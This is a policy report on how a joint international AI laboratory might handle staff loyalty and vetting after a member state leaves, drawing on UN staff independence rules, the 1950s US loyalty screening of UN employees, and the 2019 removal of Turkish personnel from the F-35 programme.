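# Staff loyalty and vetting when a member of a joint AI project turns adversarial

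## Who works for an international project, and what they owe their governments

A joint AI project is a laboratory that several states set up by treaty, fund together and staff with people from all of them. If one of those states leaves or the others force it out, the laboratory must decide what to do about staff who are citizens of that state. No joint AI laboratory has had to make this decision yet, but other international bodies have dealt with versions of the problem since the 1920s, and their rules are the most likely model for an AI laboratory's rules.

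Suppose a joint AI laboratory has five member states, and the government of one announces that it has left and now regards the project as a threat. Some forty of its citizens are still working at the laboratory, under different arrangements. One is an engineer who trains new models on a contract with the laboratory itself. Another is on a three-year loan from her country's defence research institute, which is keeping her old post open. A third works for a university in that country and visits to use the laboratory's computers. A fourth works for an engineering firm that services the cooling plant.

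Each of them may now lose their job, their access to code, models and machine rooms, or their right to live in the country. Different authorities decide on employment, access and residence, although the three are easily treated as a single question of whether the person can stay.

The organisation decides whom it employs. Under *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints the United Nations' staff. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, the founding treaty is the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under it, the Council of member states appoints and dismisses staff on the Director-General's recommendation, so the delegates of other governments could vote on the engineer's job. The laboratory's management grants or cuts access, within any conditions that members attach to secrets they have shared. At CERN,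 no member has to share information if it thinks that doing so would harm its security. The host state, where the organisation is located, controls residence. The article of CERN's convention that lets members withhold information also leaves their laws on entry, residence and departure unchanged.

The laboratory, the host state and the security office may reach different decisions about the same person. The laboratory may want to keep an engineer whose residence permit the host state refuses to renew. Or the host state may be willing to let him stay while the security office bars him from every system, so he keeps his salary and flat but can't log in.

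### Four ways in

An international project can have a mixed workforce. One example is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union's atomic energy community, so it resembles a joint AI laboratory run by great powers more closely than most international projects do. According to the treaty text annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), ITER's staff consists of direct employees and people seconded by the members, and members may also send visiting researchers.

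The direct employee is an international official, who works for the organisation itself and may not take instructions from any government. His home state cannot recall him and has no power over his contract, though it can still make his life difficult, for instance by refusing to renew his passport.

Seconded staff are on loan from a government, which remains their employer or keeps a post for them to return to. The home state can end the secondment with a letter. The ITER treaty lists seconded staff among the members' contributions in kind, under the same heading as components and materials. A state that stops contributing would presumably take back its staff as well as its hardware.

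The visitor from the university is an affiliated user, a researcher who works at the laboratory but is paid by an outside institute. CERN's Convention puts invited outsiders under the Director-General's authority while they are on the site, but it does not make them staff. Its ban on outside instructions covers only the Director-General and the staff. If the institute belongs to the state that left the project, that state can use the researcher's salary to put pressure on them.

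The cooling technician answers to a firm, which is subject to the law of the country where it is registered. Drafters have sometimes provided for such workers, as in the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which defines "staff" to include guards. The agency's guards therefore have the same duty of independence as its scientists. An AI laboratory that hired its guards and data-centre technicians through contractors would not have this protection unless it wrote the duty into the contracts.

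What a home government can do to a person therefore depends a good deal on how he came to the laboratory, and more on that than on his passport alone. Employers who want to exclude people can accordingly do so by nationality or by affiliation. A nationality rule excludes everyone who holds a given citizenship, which would include all four people in the example. An affiliation rule excludes everyone who works for a given state's institutions, whatever their citizenship. It would exclude the woman from the defence institute and the university visitor, along with any foreigner who worked for the same university, but not the engineer. The alternative to both is individual assessment, in which the employer decides each case on evidence about that person.

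### How a state departs

"Departed member" here means any state that has withdrawn from a joint project, or that the project or its other members have suspended, expelled or sanctioned. These cases differ greatly in law, which affects how long the laboratory has to prepare.

Withdrawal is the state's own choice. A member of the IAEA may now leave at any time by written notice, and the clause sets no waiting period. At CERN, whose financial year is the calendar year, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the one in which the government gives notice. A government that gave notice on 2 January 2027 would remain a member until 31 December 2028. For nearly two years it would keep its seat and vote in the Council that appoints and dismisses staff, however hostile it had become. The overnight departure in the example could happen under the IAEA's clause but not under CERN's.

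A suspended state remains a member but cannot exercise its rights, while expulsion ends its membership. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a state for persistent violations if the Board of Governors recommends it and two-thirds of the members present and voting agree. The Conference's listed powers do not include expulsion. Under Article 6 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly can expel a persistent violator, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. CERN can expel a state simply for failing to meet its obligations, by a vote of two-thirds of all its member states.

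Sanctions, by contrast, need no vote inside the organisation. States impose them under their own laws against another country, its firms or particular people. A state can be a full member of the laboratory in good standing while the host country's sanctions make it a crime to give that member's nationals certain technology.

None of these exit clauses mentions staff. The IAEA Statute provides for a leaving member's project contracts and its share of that year's budget, but not for its citizens on the payroll. Their position therefore depends on the general law of the international civil service.

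### Where the independence rule comes from

The earliest permanent international offices had no staff of their own in the modern sense. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, writes that the Swiss government supervised the telegraph and postal bureaux of the nineteenth century, while the people who ran the Rhine and Danube commissions took instructions from their own governments. One critic said that such work was international only in the way that a crowd at the Gare du Nord is. The International Institute of Agriculture, founded in 1905, forbade its staff to take instructions from governments, but the rule made little difference. 42 of its 53 employees were Italian, and the Italian government in effect controlled it.

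The League of Nations, formed after the First World War as the predecessor to the United Nations, made the first serious attempt at an international staff. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, contained almost nothing on how to organize one. Gram-Skjoldager writes in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations* that the first Secretary-General, the British diplomat Eric Drummond, was more or less free to decide for himself.

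Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the British war cabinet, wanted to staff the League with officials on short loans from national foreign ministries, as Burley recounts in *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961), an Oxford lecture by the second Secretary-General of the United Nations, describes Hankey's plan as having nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. Each government would have paid and directed its own delegation. Under this plan, a state that left the League would have taken its people home with little dispute. Drummond instead wanted staff of many nationalities who answered to the Secretary-General alone. His plan prevailed, so the League had officials who might stay on after their own country left.

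Two League of Nations reports established the principle that international officials serve their organisation, not their own governments, while in office. In May 1920 Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, reported that people who joined the Secretariat temporarily stopped being servants of their own country and became "the servants only of the League of Nations". He also proposed that they accept no honours or decorations while in office, except for earlier services, since a medal from any government might weaken their sense of where their duty lay. The Noblemaire report of 1921 warned that if the League drew its staff mainly from national administrations, officials would be thinking about promotion at home and be tempted to support the national view. It recommended competitive selection in place of patronage.

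Staff regulations of 1922 made this law. Officials were responsible only to the Secretary-General and could not seek or receive instructions from any other authority. In 1932 the League added a declaration for every official to sign, promising to act "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and with only the League's interests in view. The IAEA's *Oath of Office*, which its Director General still swears, contains the same phrase.

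Hammarskjöld thought the League had shown that an independent staff was workable and efficient, but Tavadian gives a darker account of the later years. The Covenant required the Council to approve appointments. There is no evidence that any member used this to block a candidate, but Italy and Germany pressed hard in the late 1920s for posts for men they considered reliable. As the first generation left, diplomats on loan from Italy, Germany, Japan and Spain filled many of the gaps. All four governments later quit the League. The worst lapse came in June 1940, when Joseph Avenol, Drummond's French successor as Secretary-General, removed every British official from the Secretariat and privately pledged his allegiance to Marshal Pétain. Avenol had been a League official for well over a decade by then, so long service did not guarantee loyalty to the League.

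The founders of the United Nations responded by moving the rule from staff regulations into the Charter. Hammarskjöld credited the four powers that sponsored the San Francisco conference and Tavadian credits Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay, but both record that the vote was unanimous. Delegates disagreed more in London later in 1945, when one delegation proposed that no one should get a post without the consent of his own government. It argued, plausibly, that the Secretariat needed governments' confidence. Most states rejected the proposal because a government that can refuse an appointment can also put pressure on the person who makes it.

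Article 100 of the UN Charter says that the Secretary-General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions" from governments or other outside authorities. They must also avoid conduct that might cast doubt on their position as officials who answer only to the organisation. Each member state undertakes to respect the exclusively international character of these officials' responsibilities and not to seek to influence how they carry them out. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in recruitment, with due regard to hiring on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Neither article makes a staff member's job depend on whether their home state is a member.

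Other treaties copied the pattern closely. Article VI of CERN's Convention and Article 7 of the ITER agreement each contain the ban on instructions and the promise by the members. Article VII of the IAEA Statute does too, and it also bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, a duty the Charter article lacks. That clause would matter most to an AI laboratory, because its staff might know how to rebuild its best model.

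The ITER text's rule on recruitment differs from the Charter's. It provides for an adequate distribution of posts among the members in relation to their contributions. A state that leaves contributes nothing, so its citizens lose any claim to posts based on its share. On the face of the text, they do not lose the posts they already hold.

The second half of the rule, the promise to leave the staff alone, binds only members. A suspended or sanctioned state is still a member and still owes that promise, but a state that has withdrawn or been expelled does not. The official's own duty continues after his state leaves; the United Nations, in its digest of practice under Article 100, calls it a continuing responsibility. So the engineer in the example must still refuse instructions from home, even though the treaty no longer bars his government from sending them. His legal protection may shrink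 as well. CERN's Convention provides for staff immunities in the territories of member states, so he could have none while visiting his parents in a former member state.

### What an oath can and cannot do

The oath forbids officials to take orders from their home governments, and in practice it also restricts some of their private conduct. *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (Inter Press Service, 2026) reports that in 2026 UN managers warned staff to stay out of the public contest over the next Secretary-General. The warning applied on every platform, even to views that staff labelled as personal.

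Burley explains that Drummond did not think loyalty to the organisation required staff to give up their national identity, only to put international interests first. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought this impossible and told an American journalist that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Speaking to the press two weeks after the Oxford lecture, Hammarskjöld agreed that nobody worth anything is without ideals and attachments, but held that a person of integrity can still act neutrally. That is a claim about character, and Hammarskjöld was an interested party, since Moscow was then attacking his own neutrality over the Congo. But his distinction between attachments and conduct is useful, because conduct is what an employer can reasonably check.

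The oath is weaker against pressure applied through someone else. Suppose the police in the engineer's home town visit his mother and ask about his work. He has not yet received an instruction. When one comes, he must refuse it, even though none of these treaties protects his mother.

The oath also does not settle how far an organization can count on the loyalty of officials who will one day go home. The commission that prepared the United Nations in 1945 concluded that officials on temporary loan, who depend on a national administration for their future, could not be expected "fully to subordinate" their country's interests to the international one. Hammarskjöld, the rule's best-known defender, took a milder view. He reported that seconded officials had done valuable work and kept to their obligations, and he welcomed a reasonable number of them, but he expected trouble if short-term officials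 made up more than about a third of the Secretariat. He still let nationality count in assigning work, since he thought it good policy to avoid giving seconded officials assignments in which their status and nationality might embarrass them or the parties concerned.

At a laboratory modelled on ITER, the worry would extend to direct employees as well as seconded staff, because all ITER appointments run for up to five years. Everyone there has a next job to think about, and many are most likely to find it in their home country.

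### The same person, seen by a security officer

Governments deal with doubtful loyalties through vetting and security clearances. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before they get access to sensitive work and while they have it. A security clearance is a formal decision, normally by the person's own government, that they may see classified information. Both are meant to keep out or catch insiders, which in this field means people with authorised access who leak, steal or sabotage.

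International organisations are badly placed to vet staff themselves. Hammarskjöld pointed out that the United Nations could not have an investigating agency like those of its members, and had to accept their help with information about candidates while reserving the decision for itself. This arrangement fails for citizens of a member that has just left, because their own government has the best records on them and nobody would trust what it sent.

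The remaining members will have information and opinions too. When American authorities investigated the loyalty of their own citizens at the United Nations in 1952 and 1953, the Secretary-General held that if he dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence it would not show him, he would in effect be taking instructions from that government. The principle is just as awkward for a laboratory whose four remaining members demand that it dismiss the citizens of the fifth, because Article 100 of the UN Charter covers instructions from any government, including friendly ones.

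The employer therefore faces conflicting demands from the independence rule and the security officer. Under the rule, an official's nationality is no evidence of where his duty lies, so the employer should ignore it when judging his loyalty. The security officer wants to know whether a hostile government could put pressure on him through his family, his pension or his next post, or by calling him home. The engineer may be sincere in his oath and still be open to pressure because his mother lives in the capital. If the laboratory ignores this, it runs a foreseeable risk of leaks. If it removes him to avoid that risk, it punishes someone who has done nothing wrong, loses his skill, and gives his colleagues from the other four states reason to worry about their own positions if their governments fall out with the project.

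Evidence about which of these harms is greater has to come from other kinds of organisation. Past exclusions at the United Nations, in the F-35 fighter programme and at CERN show what employers did under political pressure and what they lost by it, but not what the excluded people would have done had they stayed. Court and tribunal rulings describe individuals in detail, but judges mostly ask whether the employer kept to its own rules and seldom whether the danger was real, and the rulings omit people who left quietly. The personnel records of bodies that lost members show whether jobs survived, though most of those bodies had few secrets worth stealing.

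Spy cases are the most vivid evidence and perhaps the easiest to misread, because they include only the spies who were caught and leave out colleagues of the same nationality who took nothing. Statistics on insiders should include those colleagues, but an employer that rejected foreigners has no data on how they would have behaved inside, and those it hired had already been screened. Clearance rules show what governments demand of each other, but don't prove that the demands work. The practice of AI companies is closest in subject matter, but a company answers chiefly to the government of one country, and the plans for a joint laboratory have not been carried out.

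## The loyalty investigations of Americans at the United Nations

From 1949 to 1986 the United States government checked the loyalty of Americans who worked for the United Nations or wanted to. It suspected some of them of serving the Soviet Union. The United States remained a member throughout, hosted the organization and paid about a third of its budget. The episode is still relevant to a joint laboratory that a member has left, because it shows what happened when a powerful government decided that certain international officials were dangerous and pressed their employer to remove them.

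### From a secret arrangement to open dismissals

The United Nations had to recruit a large staff quickly after 1945, and many of the recruits were Americans. Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, asked the US government to suggest qualified people. It declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choices, according to a speech by Lie that the Liberian delegate quoted in the United Nations' *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953).

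In July 1949 the United Nations published a letter reminding the US Secretary of State that the Secretary-General and the General Assembly were responsible for administering the Secretariat. That autumn, however, the State Department secretly arranged to give Secretary-General Trygve Lie adverse comments on American employees and candidates. Matthews (1953), in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that these comments had to be very brief because the information behind them was classified. State Department historians later looked for papers on the arrangement and found none, but the National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the FBI's loyalty files, records that Lie asked for such clearances in 1949 over the objections of Russia, Canada and groups of UN employees.

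At this stage Lie did not believe he could dismiss anyone for being a communist. To act on one of the Department's comments, he had to find some other ground in the Staff Regulations, so the staff member presumably never heard the real allegation.

In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence for criminal charges, began to investigate communist infiltration of the UN Secretariat. The Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee held hearings on the same subject. Both asked American staff about Communist Party membership and espionage. Some refused to answer, relying on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which nobody has to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The grand jury charged nobody, but it issued a statement criticising the United Nations and the State Department. Time magazine reported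 that nearly everybody now admitted that some 50 American communists or suspects had moved from government jobs in Washington to the Secretariat. Secretary-General Trygve Lie suspended staff who had refused to answer, or put them on leave, and then dismissed some of them.

Abraham Feller, the United Nations' general counsel and Lie's chief legal adviser during these months, killed himself on 13 November 1952, three days after Lie announced his resignation. Lie attributed Feller's death partly to the strain of defending the staff against reckless accusations.

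Lie was unsure whether he could lawfully dismiss permanent officials for refusing to answer, so he asked three lawyers: William Mitchell, a former US Attorney General; Sir Edwin Herbert, who had run British censorship during the war; and Veldekens, a Belgian professor of law. On 29 November they advised that the Secretary-General should refuse to hire an American, or dismiss one already on staff, if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the person had engaged, or was likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States.

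Widener's *U.N. Judgment Day*, a hostile American pamphlet of 1953, sets out some of their reasoning. They thought the host country was in a special position because any other government could keep a suspect citizen away from New York by refusing him a passport, but an American needed no passport to go there. They also argued that a person could properly invoke the Fifth Amendment only if he believed his answer would be evidence of a crime, and that an official who did so had therefore made himself unfit for his post.

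On 5 December Lie told the staff that he would base his policy on this opinion. The same day he paid termination indemnities to the permanent officials he was dismissing for their silence, although the Staff Regulations forbade indemnities for anyone summarily dismissed for serious misconduct. On 1 April 1953, however, he told the General Assembly that he had not accepted the jurists' view that a host country deserves special consideration when the organisation decides whether to employ that country's nationals.

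### How Executive Order 10422 worked

President Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953, in his last days in office, and cited the jurists' opinion in its preamble. Under the original text (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10422*), the Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of every American he employed or was considering. The US Civil Service Commission then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police, and consulted the person's schools, former employers and referees. The FBI carried out a "full field investigation" of everyone on the internationally recruited staff, and of other staff if the first search had turned up something derogatory. In a full field investigation, FBI agents make their own inquiries about a person.

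A loyalty board then asked whether, on all the evidence, there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person". The board could consider espionage, sabotage and advocacy of revolution, but also "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had listed as communist or subversive, so a person could fail the test without ever having broken a law or handled a secret.

President Eisenhower amended the order in June 1953 by Executive Order 10459. Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor, explained the changes in a report on personnel policy (United Nations, 1953). Eisenhower kept the older test of reasonable doubt for international staff, although he had just introduced a stricter one for the US government's own employees, whose employment had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". He gave the cases of international staff to a new International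 Organizations Employees Loyalty Board of at least three Civil Service officials. Anyone about whom the FBI had found derogatory information received the allegations in writing and could answer them, bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses. But the Board could withhold information when it thought national security required this, and still count that information against the employee. The amended order also removed the right of appeal in Truman's version.

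The Board sent its finding to the Secretary-General through the State Department, with as much of its reasoning as it thought safe to release. Matthews openly explained that the finding was only advisory because the Secretary-General was to apply the jurists' test of reasonable grounds to believe in subversion, not the Board's test of doubtful loyalty. He expected this difference to help persuade other members that Washington was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. He also hoped that the information Washington supplied would lead the Secretary-General to the Board's conclusion.

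*Memorandum for the Files* (Franklin, 1953) records an August 1953 meeting at which the Board's members discussed how to use their power to send derogatory information before any hearing. For serving staff, the Board decided to wait unless the rest of the investigation was unlikely to change the findings, since an employee could appeal a dismissal to a tribunal. It would send information about applicants more freely. A State Department official pointed out that a Secretary-General who heard something bad about an applicant might choose someone else, which would end the investigation. The applicant would lose the job without a hearing and perhaps without learning why. The same official said that evidence of "extreme political activity" would help the Secretary-General get rid of undesirable Americans. By then, four employees had refused to fill in the forms, and officials were arranging to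 investigate them anyway.

The order reached other organisations through agreements between their heads and the State Department, and some of them co-operated only in part. The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files, according to the National Archives. But Breyer (1984), in *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al., Defendants, Appellants*, a US appeals court ruling, found that WHO had had a loyalty screening agreement with the United States since 1953, and apparently with no other country. WHO would not proceed with an American's application until he had gone through the check, which let Washington delay or discourage applicants.

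The order covered only Americans and required individual assessments, which most of them passed, so nationality alone did not decide the outcome. But an employer that investigates only one nationality subjects those employees to delay and intrusion that their colleagues avoid, even if it clears them all.

### Lie's defence and the objections to it

Lie defended himself before the General Assembly on 10 March 1953. He had always held that nobody in the Secretariat should subvert the government of any member state. He described the background to the investigations as American fears of communist infiltration and the Korean War, in which the United States had suffered over 130,000 casualties. Other members also interfered. He had never been able to recruit Soviet citizens in a way that respected his independence, and the five communist members had refused to recognise him as Secretary-General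 since 1950 because of his stand on Korea. He asked the delegates to decide whether he had been right or wrong, and to take responsibility for the answer.

Britain largely accepted his policy and wanted to balance the security of host countries against the independence of the staff. Liberia's delegate thought that each state must be the sole judge of its own security. But he also held that citizens are loyal until proven otherwise, that the Secretary-General had no right to question anyone's loyalty, and that any policy must apply to all nationalities alike. The last condition was hard to meet, because if every government could screen its citizens as the United States did, the Secretariat would come close to the system of government consent that most states had rejected in 1945.

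Other governments had considerable reservations about accepting the jurists' opinion in full. Matthews listed India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France as the most significant of them. Several delegates told the Americans privately that the opinion would make staff so subject to their own governments that the United Nations could not recruit an independent staff. Lie was also in dispute with the staff. In the Assembly debate, one delegate recalled that Lie had dismissed three members of the Staff Committee, including its chairman and secretary, at the end of 1950. United Nations records show that the delegate added that the Staff Association had accused Lie of trying to break it, and that the Administrative Tribunal had found several of the dismissals illegal.

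Matthews warned that if the Assembly blocked the removal of subversive Americans, Congress would almost certainly withhold money or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. A bill with criminal penalties was already before the Senate. Matthews believed that most members would support the jurists only if convinced that nothing else would keep the support of the United States, the UN's largest contributor. The Assembly avoided a decision on the jurists' opinion. Its resolution of 1 April 1953 quoted Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter and expressed confidence that the Secretary-General would bear them in mind.

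### The tribunals and the International Court

Twenty-one of the dismissed Americans took their cases to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, which gave its judgments on 21 August 1953. The outcomes corresponded closely to the type of contract each person had held.

| Contract and form of dismissal | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, terminated | 10 | 9 lost, 1 won |
| Permanent, terminated | 10 | All 10 won |
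| Permanent, summarily dismissed | 1 | Returned to the internal appeals board |

The judges held that the Secretary-General had wide discretion over temporary staff. They would not replace his opinion with their own unless he had acted from an improper motive. The one successful temporary employee won because membership of a political party alone was not a lawful reason for dismissal.

Permanent staff could lose their posts only on the grounds listed in the Staff Regulations. Lie had relied on "unsatisfactory services", but the judges read this as covering only professional work, and the staff had stayed silent as private citizens. The judges also refused to treat silence as serious misconduct, because American case law on the Fifth Amendment was complicated and a witness could have several reasons for invoking it. Lie had found the law so obscure that he consulted three jurists, and he had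 paid indemnities that the rules forbade in cases of serious misconduct.

The tribunal decided whether the organisation had kept to its contracts and did not examine whether any of these people was a danger. Someone with a weaker contract could lose on much the same facts.

The tribunal had ordered the United Nations to reinstate four of the staff who had won their cases. Hammarskjöld refused, as the tribunal's statute allowed, and the judges set compensation instead. Individual awards ranged from $4,730 to $40,000, plus back pay and legal costs. Hammarskjöld also asked the Assembly for stricter staff rules. He wanted a ban on political activity other than voting, unless the Secretary-General had authorised it, and wider power to end permanent appointments. He planned to review each permanent official every five years, covering both integrity and performance. He insisted that these proposals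 were general and had nothing to do with any one country.

The awards totalled 179,420 dollars, a small sum for the organisation, but the Assembly had to approve the money and some members did not want to. The casebook *Judicial Decisions on the Law of International Organizations* reproduces the main arguments. Australia's delegate compared the Assembly to a parliament, which alone can authorise public spending. In his view, it could not give that power to a tribunal, and it could refuse or reduce an award it found unreasonable. New Zealand's delegate replied that the Assembly could change the tribunal's powers for the future, but that interfering with judgments people had already won would in almost every case be a denial of justice.

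The Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' own court. On 13 July 1954 the judges advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse. Staff could not sue the United Nations in national courts, and the judges thought that leaving them without a remedy would hardly fit the Charter's aims, so the Assembly had an implied power to create a tribunal. It could have created one that only gave advice, but it had chosen a court whose judgments were final. Those judgments bound the United Nations as the employer, and therefore the Assembly as part of it. The Assembly's power over the budget did not allow it to refuse, because some spending arises from obligations the organisation has already incurred, and the Assembly has to honour them.

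The General Assembly paid the compensation that the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to dismissed staff. In 1955 it created a procedure that let member states, among others, ask for the International Court of Justice to review the tribunal's judgments in cases between the organisation and its staff.

The Loyalty Board also investigated Americans at UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency in Paris. Peter Duberg, who worked there on a fixed-term contract, refused to answer the Board's questionnaire or to appear when it sat in Paris in 1954. UNESCO's Director-General, himself an American, concluded that Duberg lacked the integrity the post required and let his contract run out. Duberg complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears UNESCO's staff disputes, and won in April 1955. The judges held that an official's refusal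 to co-operate with his own government's loyalty inquiry did not prove a lack of integrity. They added that the head of an international organisation would misuse his authority if he helped to carry out one member's policy towards its citizens, and that no official could then feel secure in matters of conscience. Three colleagues, Leff, Wilcox and Bernstein, won similar judgments that year.

UNESCO challenged all four judgments before the International Court of Justice. It argued that nobody has a right to have a fixed-term contract renewed, so the tribunal should never have heard the complaints. In October 1956 the Court disagreed by ten votes to three. The Director-General had announced that he would offer new contracts to staff who met the required standards and whose services UNESCO needed. An official he passed over could therefore make a genuine complaint about the terms of his employment.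 The Court did not review whether the tribunal had been right about Duberg's integrity.

The UNESCO rulings matter more than the 1953 judgments for a laboratory with fixed-term appointments like ITER's. An employer under pressure might well let contracts expire instead of dismissing anyone. Duberg's case suggests that a tribunal could still review the reasons for not renewing them, at least where the employer has given staff some expectation of renewal.

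### How the programme ended

Presidents narrowed the order over the years. The FBI's role shrank after 1958, when the Civil Service Commission took over the routine investigations. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) includes a 1975 amendment under which sympathy with a suspect group no longer counted. The Board had to look for active participation, or for knowing membership with the intent to further unlawful aims.

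Two people whom the government had cleared brought the cases that ended the programme. One was David Ozonoff, a doctor who had written a study for WHO after a full FBI investigation in 1970 that took several months. He wanted to work there again without another investigation. Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, ruled for him in 1984. Breyer reasoned that people who hoped for a WHO job would avoid lawful opinions and associations that might count against them, and that deterring them in this way violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. He also noted that the government had identified no tangible harm to American security from leaving people like Ozonoff unscreened.

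William Hinton farmed in Pennsylvania, wrote books about China and advised the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia. The US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 it did not answer his request, and the clearance eventually took about twenty months. The FAO would not complete his appointment without the clearance, so in 1983 he returned to the same project as an employee of China's communist government.

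Judge Troutman struck down the whole order in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986). He found that nobody could tell from the order what counted as "derogatory information", and he called the hearing a "sham" because the Board could send such information before it took place. He also objected that the order covered every American employee, whatever the job. The government's lawyers had argued that these employees in effect represented the United States, and that an organisation assembling a balanced team should not be misled into thinking that a disloyal American represented American interests. Under Article 100 of the Charter, however, the employees were not supposed to represent those interests at all.

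Troutman forbade the government to advise any international organisation on the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen" (Roy, 1986, *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*). The government appealed and then moved to drop the appeal. It seems not to have formally removed the programme's rules. The Federal Register's text of the executive order carries no note of revocation, and *Title 5* of the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, still had a chapter for the Loyalty Board in June 2026.

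### What the screening found

In late 1953 the United Nations employed about 1,600 Americans at its headquarters, all of them subject to the order Truman had signed that January. The programme eventually covered more than 3,000 Americans across the international organisations. By November, Hammarskjöld had not received a single adverse opinion on anyone's loyalty, though the US government had sent him some information on other matters, such as ordinary criminal convictions. A second grand jury had been sitting since January and, like the first, had charged nobody.

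Ten years later, the investigations had still produced few results. Troutman cited testimony to Congress that, as of 1963, only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds. According to the National Archives' summary of the FBI's work, very few people turned out to have links with communist groups. None of these records names an American spy at the United Nations.

The programme affected more people than the count of dismissals shows. The witness who told Congress about the single dismissal added that in many instances the organisations had decided not to select a candidate because of the information they received. Nobody published the number of these candidates, who held no post and could not easily bring a case. It is also unknown how many others never applied because they did not want the FBI questioning their neighbours.

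The harm to the organisation's independence is easier to document. The Secretary-General took secret advice from one member state about whom to employ and unlawfully dismissed at least ten permanent officials. The affair also led to tighter rules on the staff's politics. In 1953 Hammarskjöld reported that a few other governments had sent him damaging information about their own citizens on his staff, though he did not say whether they were following the American example.

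It is much harder to say whether the screening prevented any leaks. There may have been few disloyal Americans to find, or the programme may have frightened them off. The FBI may also have held intelligence that it could not use in a hearing or a court, and such cases would not appear in the figures. The United Nations was also a poor place to steal American secrets. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952), Dean Acheson assured the senator that the United States sent the organisation no classified information. A laboratory with valuable models and code would have far more to lose, so the poor results of screening at the United Nations are weak evidence about how useful screening would be at a laboratory.

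Acheson also told the senator that fewer than a hundred nationals of communist-bloc countries worked at headquarters, less than 4 per cent of the staff. He said many of them were Czechs and Poles who had joined before the communists took power in their countries. The order did not apply to any of the communist-bloc nationals. In 1975 the FBI concluded that the main subversive problem at the United Nations was Russian nationals, not Americans.

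## The removal of Turkish personnel from the F-35 programme

In the summer of 2019 the United States took less than eight weeks to send home about sixty officers, pilots and mechanics whom Turkey had posted to the F-35 programme. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Much of its design is secret, so the programme resembles a joint AI laboratory more closely than the United Nations does. The Pentagon removed the Turkish staff as a group, whereas American investigators had examined their fellow citizens at the United Nations one by one.

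Turkey joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 aircraft, as Newdick (2026) notes in *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*. Turkish firms made 937 of the aircraft's parts and were the only suppliers of about 400 of them, according to *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2019).

### Why a Russian missile system cost them their places

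In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian system of radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, explained the American objection at a press conference on 7 June 2019. The S-400 is meant to shoot down aircraft like the F-35, which is itself meant to destroy such systems. If the two operated near each other for long enough, the S-400's operators could learn how the F-35 appears on their radar. The Americans feared that Russia would learn this too, and the White House called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform" in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019).

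Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs disputed this in its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019). It called the alleged danger baseless and complained that the United States had never answered its proposal for a working group with NATO.

Whoever was right, the danger came from a radar that Turkey had bought and placed on its own soil. Turkish officers in Arizona, Florida and Washington had to leave because of that purchase, not because of their conduct.

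### From the letter to the deadline

On 6 June 2019 Patrick Shanahan, the acting US Secretary of Defense, wrote to Hulusi Akar, the Turkish defence minister, that Turkey could have the S-400 or the F-35 but not both. He attached a list of measures, which TWZ published in *Here's The Pentagon's Roadmap For Booting Turkey Out Of The F-35 Program* (2019). Some took effect immediately. The Pentagon stopped accepting new Turkish trainees, reasoning that they did not need training on an aircraft Turkey would not receive, and a group due in June never came. It withdrew Turkey's invitation to a meeting of F-35 chief executives on 12 June and continued revising the programme's governing documents without Turkish input.

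Turkish F-35 personnel already in the United States could stay until 31 July, when the US military would cancel their credentials and bar them from the two training bases and from the Joint Program Office, which runs the programme from Washington. Lord stressed that these steps were reversible and that nobody had yet asked the students to leave.

On 7 June, the day of Lord's press conference, Brigadier General Todd Canterbury, the local commander at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, stopped the training of Turkish personnel there. CNN (2019) reported that he acted on his own authority and removed flight-line access for six pilots and 20 maintenance staff. They could continue living on the base.

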